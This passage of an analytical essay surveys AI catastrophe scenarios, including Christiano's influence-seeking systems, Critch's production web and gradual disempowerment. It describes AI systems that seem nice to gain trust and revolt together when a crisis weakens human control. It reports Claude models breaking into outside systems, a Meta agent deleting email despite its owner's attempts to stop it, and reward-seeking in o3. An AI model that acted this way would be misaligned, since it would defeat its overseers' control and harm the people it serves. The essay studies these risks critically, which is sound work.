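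Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomize one's moves, which would look incoherent to anyone who expected a particular move. But a defender of the research saw some value in the measure. A system that has learned skills well but learned the wrong goal should make very consistent mistakes, as the agent that went to the coin's old location did. If capable models mostly make scattered mistakes instead, that is at least weak evidence against this kind of misalignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* concluded that the experiments leave the question open, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objected that one number combines problems with different causes and remedies.

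### Later tests point in different directions

The broadest test of newer models supports part of the forecast. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of general research and customer service tasks. They scored a model's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which it succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0.

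Consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency measure counts successes as well as failures, so we can't tell from it what share of the errors was inconsistent. The newest models did, however, break safety rules much less often.

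*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) comes closer to the original question and predicts that variance will make up a growing share of error as models get larger. It also describes how variance turns into bias during a run. A model picks each word partly by chance, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. A slip that differs between runs can therefore become a persistent error within one run, a kind of consistency Hägele and colleagues did not measure.

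Other results suggest the opposite. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so asking again tends to produce the same wrong answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that wrong answers were more concentrated in larger models and in those built for reasoning, but it included only questions where the most common answer was wrong, which favours consistent mistakes. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), larger Qwen3 models gave more consistent answers across rewordings of a question, and reasoning further increased that consistency.

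Some of these findings may be compatible. Switching reasoning on could make errors more consistent in general, even if unusually long runs are still the most erratic. The disagreement over size remains, so error incoherence is a poor basis for predicting what a far more capable system would do. The warning about long tasks still deserves attention because companies are giving agents longer ones.

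### Accidents that people make possible

A machine can cause an accident without behaving erratically. In the incidents where Claude models broke into outside systems, they were persistently pursuing an exercise that a human configuration error had connected to the internet. Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) collects examples of human error (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward during training. Human raters had been giving sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce the most explicit text it could, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and found out only after training had finished. The model behaved consistently, so its error would count almost entirely as bias.

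In another example, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an agent to her email account. It began deleting messages and kept going, despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer. An agent inside Meta also posted inaccurate advice without approval. An employee followed the advice, and for a time staff could see sensitive data they had no permission to view.

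Kendiukhov argues that well-known takeover scenarios overestimate human competence. The defenders in them are reasonably capable, so the AI system has to be brilliant to win. A system only slightly better than humans might do enormous harm if nobody responded sensibly. In Kendiukhov's scenarios, a government orders a company to turn off its safety filters because they hurt industry, a laboratory leaves out a safety technique that would add 2% to its costs, and officials play down the first deaths. People also openly help a visibly misaligned system, for profit or because they prefer its goals to humanity's.

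Some of these systems do have bad goals, so the harm is not always accidental. But none of them has a plan clever enough to defeat competent opponents. Humans contribute to the harm, and sometimes they knowingly help the systems cause it.

A commenter objected that a less capable system is also much less likely to kill everyone. A smaller disaster might wreck chip factories and laboratories and halt AI development. The commenter imagined an internet so full of scams, faulty code and hidden backdoors that people return to paper. This is a good objection to the argument for extinction by incompetence, but such an outcome would still be a catastrophe. Another commenter hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov's examples show that people in leading companies make elementary mistakes, but not how often they do so, and the damage in each case was limited.

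### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of AI catastrophe, including the accidents above, centre on an identifiable disaster. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event" that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential, as opposed to several events that are bad only when taken together.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the usual view of this risk, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, overlooks another way a catastrophe could happen. According to her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

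| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems with local effects |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, through nearly all of society | Through particular clusters of connected institutions |
| How it develops | It accelerates with nothing to check it | It builds up, with partial recoveries, until a collapse |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that Bostrom had already described a slow catastrophe in 2002, in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Kasirzadeh's version, by contrast, ends suddenly, so Ord could reply that her triggering event *is* the decisive moment. But a society in better condition would have survived the same event, whereas no amount of public trust would stop the paperclip maker.

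### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of nearly everything people do. Five kinds of harm have been growing for years:

- *Manipulation.* Faked videos and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate until rational discussion is almost impossible. Each success leaves people easier to manipulate the next time.
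- *Insecurity.* Criminals break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine.
- *Surveillance and lost trust.* Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. People censor themselves because somebody *might* be watching, and they stop trusting the institutions that govern them.
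- *Economic destabilisation.* Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.
- *Rights violations.* AI systems collect personal data on everyone and single people out for unfair scrutiny, often with no way for them to challenge it.

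Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

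Kasirzadeh does not say who launched the cyberattack, and it makes little difference to her argument. The scenario does not require any AI system to seek power, and some systems contribute to the harm by working exactly as their owners intend. The humans who suffer that harm also contribute to it, as propagandists, criminals, officials, investors and ordinary users.

### How small losses cross a threshold

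Kasirzadeh borrows her explanation from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts behave together. A disturbance starts in one place, travels along connections, grows as failures cause further failures, and may push the whole system past a tipping point. Feedback can keep the process going, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

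Made-up numbers can show why the interactions matter. Suppose a society's resilience, meaning the size of the largest shock it can recover from, starts at 100. Each of the five harms reduces it by 10, leaving 50. A blackout of size 40 would then be terrible, but society would recover.

The harms could also make one another worse. People who distrust the authorities ignore warnings about fraud, for instance, and people who have lost their jobs are easier to recruit with propaganda. If each of the ten possible pairs of harms removes a further 2 points, resilience falls by another 20, to 30, and society can no longer survive the same blackout.

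Remove any one of the harms, and the other four cost 40 on their own and 12 through their six pairs. Resilience is 48, so society recovers. Any of the five could therefore claim that the others caused the collapse, and dealing with any of them in time would have prevented it. (The example leaves out repair. Societies also adapt, so the harms have to build up faster than people can put them right.)

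The hardest claim to defend is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world, but societies survived it, so it does little to show that they could not recover from something worse.

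Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that the world is complex too, and that researchers should simulate it and look for early warning signs. That is a reasonable research plan, but until someone carries it out, her scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, not how likely it is. She sees no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than a decisive catastrophe. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes slow-catastrophe scenarios more widely, including hers.

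### Is it AI that fails, or society?

In the nuclear accident, the AI system fails in a society that may be perfectly healthy, whereas in the perfect storm, society loses its ability to recover, which AI has helped weaken. Propaganda, surveillance and financial crashes all existed before AI, so calling the result an *AI* catastrophe requires showing that AI made these harms so much cheaper, faster or more widespread that society crossed a threshold it would not otherwise have crossed. Kasirzadeh describes how this could happen but does not separate AI's contribution from that of other causes.

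If society is the weak point, then spare parts for power grids, independent courts and trustworthy news would reduce the danger even if nobody made AI models safer. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, comparable to controls on nuclear weapons. She also wants a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they learn, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system.

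Kasirzadeh's argument also undermines the dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If bias, fraud and surveillance can add up to an existential catastrophe, work on them is partly work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues persuasively that the two subjects can't be kept entirely apart. But it doesn't follow that every social harm brings collapse closer, and a harm can be worth preventing even if it doesn't.

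### Harms without an incident

Unlike an accident, an accumulating harm may never produce a single event that anyone would report. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give the example of someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many conversations, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep confirming them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

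The example is hypothetical, but research on social media has found comparable feedback. In one study, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Users and companies can produce this result without intending it, while both pursue reasonable goals.

Li and colleagues identify three reasons why such harms escape attention. They are hard to see, because a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no clear record. Their causes are hard to establish. If a lonely person uses an assistant a great deal, the use may have caused the loneliness, the loneliness may have led to the use, or both. The harms are also hard to measure, because somebody must first decide what counts as harm, over what period and compared with what. Averages can mislead too, since heavy social media use went with better moods in some teenagers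 and worse moods in others.

They are more cautious than Kasirzadeh and do not claim that these harms are as severe as existential threats. They also mention studies in which AI companions made people feel less lonely, at least for a while. They criticise testing that checks answers one at a time, because a developer that finds nothing unacceptable this way still has no evidence about what months of use will do. An organisation can mistake this lack of evidence for good news, especially if it treats whatever it can easily count as a complete account of safety.

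## Institutions that optimise what can be measured

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) bases an account of catastrophe on this preference for whatever is easy to count. It describes how AI could make companies, police forces and governments extremely good at meeting their targets while people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second part, some AI systems seek power for themselves, and human control breaks down suddenly. Christiano considered these the most important problems if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want, but he said in the discussion of the post that he expected people to succeed well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

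### Getting what you measure

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, between feeling certain and knowing something, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

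Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and others, because a system can test a huge number of strategies against a metric but not against an aim that nobody knows how to score.

People would try to harness this power with proxies, measures that stand in for what they want. Profit, for example, is a proxy for the value a company provides to its customers. At first, companies would make most of their profit by selling things people want. Eventually the most profitable methods would be manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who tried to use their profits to change the world would end up surrounded by advisers who manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. Legislatures would pass laws that seemed to solve problems, and would maintain that impression by making the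 real problems harder to see.

For a while people notice and respond with better measures or new restrictions. But as the economy becomes more complex, they need AI systems to make these fixes too, and those systems learn by trial and error to meet measurable targets of their own. Millions of other systems pursuing simple goals also resist any large reform. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

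In the outcome Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people sense a problem, but their demands for reform are poorly aimed. Educated observers disagree, partly because people really are getting richer. Christiano allows that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

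This part of the story can happen without any AI system wanting power or openly hurting anyone. Christiano later explained that he expected developers to succeed in training AI not to do things that would look terrible on video. In the story, humans still invest, vote and buy things, but their decisions no longer have the effects they intend.

Other researchers doubted that society would stay in this condition for long. One thought people would use AI to improve their own reasoning, so their reasoning would not fall so far behind. Another argued that people would soon undo the damage if they had fairly trustworthy AI, and would lose control altogether if they didn't. Christiano agreed that the slow part might last only about a year if technology was advancing very fast. He had focused on it because he thought it was the last period in which people could change the outcome.

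### A police force with ten units of effort

Christiano predicts that police forces will reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but will eventually do so by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. A hypothetical example with numbers can show how a force might start doing this without anyone changing its target.

Suppose a town would have 100 crimes a year without any police work, and residents would report all of them. The government judges the police by reported crime. The police have ten units of effort to divide between preventing crime and suppressing complaints, perhaps by making the online form exhausting to complete. Each unit of prevention cuts both real and reported crime by 1. Each unit of suppression cuts only reported crime, by 0.5 before AI and by 3 with AI, which can work out what will discourage each person from complaining.

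| How the force spends its ten units | Real crimes | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|
| All on prevention | 90 | 90 |
| All on suppression, before AI | 100 | 95 |
| All on suppression, with AI | 100 | 70 |

Before AI, even a police chief who cares only about the statistics will prevent crime, because that produces the lowest figure. All ten units move to suppression once a unit of it cuts reported crime by more than 1. Reported crime then falls from 90 to 70 while real crime rises from 90 to 100, and the government sees its best result ever. (In practice the first units of each activity would probably achieve more than later ones, so effort would move gradually.)

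AI might also improve prevention. If it made a unit of prevention cut crime by 4, the force would have no reason to switch. The outcome depends on which activity AI improves more. Christiano expects manipulation to win eventually, but he could be wrong about some kinds of work.

Several checks could keep the force preventing crime:

- *An independent survey of victims.* Suppose the government judges the police by a weighted average of reported crime and the survey's estimate of real crime. Prevention still earns 1 per unit, because it lowers both figures. If the survey has weight *w*, suppression earns 3 × (1 − *w*). Prevention is the better choice once the survey counts for more than two-thirds of the total.
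- *Audits with penalties.* The expected penalty for a unit of suppression has to be worth more than 2 reported crimes. If auditors catch one unit in ten, the penalty for each must be worth more than 20.
- *A separate complaints office.* If the police no longer run the system that receives complaints, suppression may become as ineffective as it was before AI.

AI could also weaken these checks. If suppression makes people afraid to answer the survey honestly, and each unit of suppression lowers the survey's estimate by 1 or more, no weighting will make prevention the better choice. If auditors catch only one unit in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 200. The failure Christiano describes becomes a catastrophe only if checks fail in this way across most of society, so it matters greatly whether people can still measure some things without relying on the systems they are checking.

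A conscientious chief could ignore the incentive and keep preventing crime. But that chief reports 90 crimes while a colleague in the next town reports 70, and a government that promotes chiefs based on reported crime will promote the colleague.

### Systems that seek influence

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes training as trying out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth do. These systems would also score well, because good performance would get them more work and trust, so their scores would not distinguish them from systems that simply do their jobs.

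Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals would give a system a reason to gain influence (the thesis of instrumental convergence), whereas few goals match what its developers intend. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried very hard to prevent it.

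Developers would struggle to weed out AI systems that seek influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Overseers also need to understand something that the systems they oversee do not. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, other AI systems have to oversee them, and those may seek influence too.

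For a long time the influence-seekers make themselves useful. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. If people handle small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one that could serve as a warning.

The breakdown probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, which creates unfamiliar conditions for the others, so more fail. Influence-seekers stop cooperating because they now expect to gain more from the chaos than from following the rules. Up to this point the scenario resembles Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, but here society also has to deal with powerful systems it cannot get rid of. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", but he also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders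 issue an order and find that it is ignored.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano used the comparison of a revolt or a coup to explain how many AI systems could turn on people at once without a shared plan. A system that rebels alone will fail, because other AI systems will stop it or alert people. If it expects many others to rebel, joining them may be worthwhile. A war could shift the systems from obedience to revolt by making it harder for people to respond. Punishing small failures might also teach systems that misconduct is worth attempting only when it is big enough to succeed. He described these conclusions as speculative, with a likelihood in the "tens of percent".

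One objection was that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would police one another. World leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but nobody expects them to. Another commenter replied that many Chinese military commanders did seize power at around the same time during the Warlord Era without strong coordination, which shows that a shared plan isn't necessary. But the commanders had their chance because the central government was already weak, so the scenario depends more on an outside shock than on the number of disloyal systems.

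The reward-seeking found in o3 fits the idea that good scores can hide what a system is pursuing, but it is not evidence that a model is gaining influence to use later.

### What Vox got wrong about "influence"

Vox's article about the two scenarios took influence to mean influence over people. It explained that a start-up has to influence investors and anyone who wants a new law has to influence members of Congress, so machine learning would produce programs that are dangerously good at persuasion. In the first scenario, humans would become irrelevant, and in the second, they would keep taking advice from the machines that had caused the disaster.

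Christiano had meant something much broader, including control of the military, and he agreed that the word had probably misled people. Another researcher complained that the post's mild language led readers to think that no robot army would seize control. Christiano accepted that robot armies were an important part of the sudden breakdown, but he was reluctant to emphasise them. He expected people to lose control before any such army could defeat a united humanity, so picturing a war might make unity look like a solution.

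Both of his scenarios assume that AI is already at work throughout the economy. If progress is fast enough, he wrote, his expectations "start to look more like the caricature" of a robot uprising, because the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory before the technology had spread. His disagreement with that picture therefore depends partly on his forecast of how fast AI will progress, and evidence of very rapid progress would weaken it.

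### The production web

Both of Christiano's scenarios require flawed AI systems, which either pursue a poor target or seek influence. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that humanity could die out without any single person or machine causing it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he defined an agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out its steps.

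His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop that friend alone. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, added that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, can explain such an outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms.

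Critch's main story, the production web, has five stages:

1. Companies buy software that recommends better business decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Automated companies start to prefer one another as trading partners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a steelmaker whose software learns that automated suppliers respond in seconds and human ones in hours.
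3. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing become able to supply one another with everything they need. Their former workers receive generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys cheap goods.
4. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. Even their boards cannot tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.
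5. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines do not.

Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves, whereas in the original the companies stop using banks. The ending is always the same, because a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Replacing one chief executive or shutting down one AI system therefore changes very little. No company has to seek power over humans for them to lose their role as customers and owners.

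Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a precedent. Trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. This is good evidence that automated systems can together cause damage that none of their owners intended. But people stepped in and reversed the damage, so it is not evidence that such a process would permanently escape human control.

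For that claim, they rely more on the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. Both comparisons show how dependence can build up, but not how an industry could carry on without people, since oil companies have human owners, lobbyists and customers who want them to continue.

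The view that no particular agent is responsible also leads to different remedies, such as reducing the pressure to compete and helping companies cooperate. Someone who focuses on the agents would instead try to give each AI system a strong preference against harming or sidelining humans. Critch thought both approaches were valuable and probably necessary. He and Russell compared regulating algorithms to regulating food. A customer can't notice a trace of lead in one meal, but lead can build up and damage mental health across a whole population, so a regulator has to set the limit.

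### Would obedient AI prevent it?

Christiano doubted that the production web could arise if each AI system served its operator. In an exchange below Critch's post, he asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake when its shareholders wanted something else. He argued that an AI chief executive that served them would explain to the board where things were heading and look for a way to avoid it. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had worked to build factories. He concluded that the companies in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

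Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first checks regularly with the board members that its decisions are what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop checking, even after it warns that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

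Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment, because the system keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what its members really want. He and Critch therefore disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch counts a system as fairly well aligned if it follows the board's instruction to go faster, but Christiano does not if following that instruction leads to the board members' deaths.

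They also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure would be. Christiano thought that keeping humans safe and comfortable would cost very little compared with the output of such an economy. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.) Critch answered that an advantage too small to alarm regulators can still add up, and that rivals will copy whichever methods win.

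Christiano then asked how the parts of rival economies focused on production would cooperate against the people they worked for, since a firm that gave away its know-how would lose to one that sold it. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. Such an agreement would explain lower prices for goods like steel, but not why the companies would turn against their owners.

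Another participant thought governments would step in, because powerful states regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and only a few governments would have to cooperate to prevent this.

A made-up example helps show what obedient AI could and could not do. Suppose 100 companies each have one owner, and each company can automate recklessly. Doing so earns its owner 3 but causes damage of 10, spread evenly over all the owners, so each loses 0.1. An owner who goes ahead gains a net 2.9 from doing so, whatever the others do. If all 100 go ahead, each gains 3 and loses 10, leaving each 7 worse off than if nobody had.

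Even with a perfectly obedient AI adviser, a single owner would not benefit from holding back alone. The adviser could explain where everyone was heading and help to negotiate a binding agreement, which might succeed because all 100 owners would benefit. Christiano is therefore right that it is hard to believe in a production web where the machines are honest and nobody acts on their warnings. Critch is also right that warnings are not enough, because somebody still has to negotiate and enforce an agreement.

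If the damage falls on people who own no companies, each AI system can serve its operator perfectly and the owners have no selfish reason to agree on anything. Christiano's argument therefore gives much stronger reassurance about shareholders than about everyone else. Critch later described a more extreme case in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), where AI might be "aligned" in the sense of obeying developers who want machines to succeed humanity.

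Critch has also become more pessimistic. In the 2021 exchange, he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about 3% to a world takeover by a single power. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put 44% on a process of this general kind in the 2030s, with the last humans dying in the 2040s. These are personal judgements, and the production web story alone does not justify numbers that high.

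### Are corporations already a kind of AI?

Companies pursued profit with little regard for other things long before anyone automated their management. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that corporations already fit a textbook definition of an intelligent agent, because they solve problems and decide how to achieve their goals. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but that people had overlooked corporations, the artificial creatures they already lived with. The novelist Charles Stross has called corporations "slow AI".

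Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, used the comparison to criticise people who fear AI. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a BuzzFeed essay published in December 2017, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang had wondered why such a clever machine would never consider whether this was a good idea. He then realised that people were already surrounded by machines that lacked this kind of insight, and that "we just call them corporations".

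Chiang accepted that the people who run companies are capable of insight, but argued that capitalism does not reward them for using it. They learn instead to let the market decide what is good, rather than judging for themselves. He concluded that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they are ruthless themselves, and that the growing power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was a more serious concern.

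The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agreed with half of this in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), writing that companies and future AI systems may both pursue a narrow goal while ignoring the rest of what people value. The people at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and the same could be true of an AI system.

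But Alexander denied that the resemblance made AI any less dangerous. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He added that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worried about superintelligence before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. This is a convincing reply to Chiang's explanation of the fear. Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly attacking unrestrained capitalism, and a person can worry about both.

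The comparison is best used to explain how an organisation can do something that few of its members would choose, and is a poor guide to how much control humans could lose. Chiang himself conceded that corporations do not operate autonomously. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study of whether AI systems should count as persons, rejects the analogy partly because corporations are groups of humans whose decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders.

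A company's dependence on people limits the harm it can do. Its staff can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and its managers need air and water like everyone else. It also makes decisions only as fast as people can meet and agree, and it cannot make a million copies of its best employee. These limits weaken as AI does more of the company's work, so ordinary corporations are a reassuring precedent only while they still depend on people.

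Law also restrains companies, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes using it to restrain AI agents in a similar way. Each agent would act through a new kind of corporation, which would give it a lawful way to acquire resources. Courts could then see what the agent owned, and if it misbehaved they could confiscate its assets and dissolve the corporation. One worry is that this would make dangerous agents richer, but the paper argues that they would otherwise gather resources where nobody could see them. The proposal might work well against a single dishonest agent, but it would do much less against the production web, where auditors can no longer follow the transactions and a court that dissolved the companies would also cut off the food supply.

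## Gradual disempowerment: when institutions stop needing people

Like companies, governments and cultures depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create their stories and pass them on. Gradual disempowerment is the slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could permanently disempower humanity even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system stages a takeover.

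80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, restates their argument in its profile *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve human interests less well.
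4. AI may outcompete people in important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which would make matters worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good and, in the extreme case, die out.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment does not require AIs to be misaligned, disobey anyone, revolt or conspire.

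The first step may seem too generous, since governments start wars and companies pollute rivers. 80,000 Hours answers that humanity has still grown in number, become richer and lived longer. Mowshowitz thinks that social systems often serve people terribly, and that modern societies survive this because they have so much wealth to spare. If he is right, the argument is more worrying, because people are relying on that wealth and not on good institutions.

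### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting or choosing one product over another. Implicit control comes from an institution's dependence on people and works even when nobody is trying to influence the institution.

Patients can influence a hospital by complaining or going elsewhere, and voters can replace the minister responsible for it. The hospital also needs nurses, who can refuse to work unsafe shifts. If machines took over the nurses' work, patients could still complain, but no group of staff could stop the hospital from running by refusing to work.

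Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It is clearest where explicit control is missing. Mowshowitz notes that even dictators have had to keep their people alive and able to work and fight, and have had to worry about rebellion. He thinks the original argument should have given more weight to rebellion, which will also become harder as states rely more on machines for force. Rulers' dependence on their people has limited how badly they treat a whole population, but it has never protected everyone, and some regimes have starved or murdered millions of people whose labour they needed.

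### How people lose influence

In the economy, the process begins with AI systems that do their jobs well. The 80,000 Hours profile describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI systems trade better than its human rivals, and AI advisers help politicians win elections and keep voters happy. Competitors adopt similar systems. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The directors keep their legal powers, but using them to overrule the AI has become expensive. Meanwhile, workers replaced by AI lose their wages, so they have less to spend and less say over what companies produce.

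Ideas that stop people from working or feeding themselves have tended to die out with the people who held them. Once machines do the work, an ideology could spread even if it ruined everyone who believed in it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group seize power, disputes much of the argument for gradual disempowerment but calls this a great point. AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch, and serve as their companions. Media companies would compete to make this content addictive, and whatever holds people's attention can also be used to change their politics.

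Governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens, who pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to care for their people. A government that lived off taxes on AI would be in the same position. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists see in some countries rich in oil or minerals.

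The token tax paper also claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared a good deal of oil money with citizens while giving them little say. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes are the crucial link and puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not be there to do the work.

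Losses in one domain can weaken the defences in another. Suppose voters want a law that protects human jobs. The companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on persuading the public that the law is backward. If the law fails to pass, the companies grow richer and can spend more next time.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. On this view, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation of business, and weak regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The paper treats social media as proof that this can happen, claiming that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies. Its only source for this is a work from 2014, which is thin support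 for such a large claim.

Davidson asked why the three domains would not reinforce one another for the better, since they start out serving people reasonably well. Rich citizens could pay for a culture they like and elect governments that protect their wealth. One of the paper's authors replied that the feedback could go either way. That is fair, but then the links between the domains only explain how trouble spreads, and something else has to start it. The best candidate is the ordinary pressure on companies and governments to use whatever works best.

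### Richer, with less say

*Relative* disempowerment happens when people's share of control over resources and decisions falls, even if their standard of living rises. *Absolute* disempowerment happens when they can no longer secure what they need.

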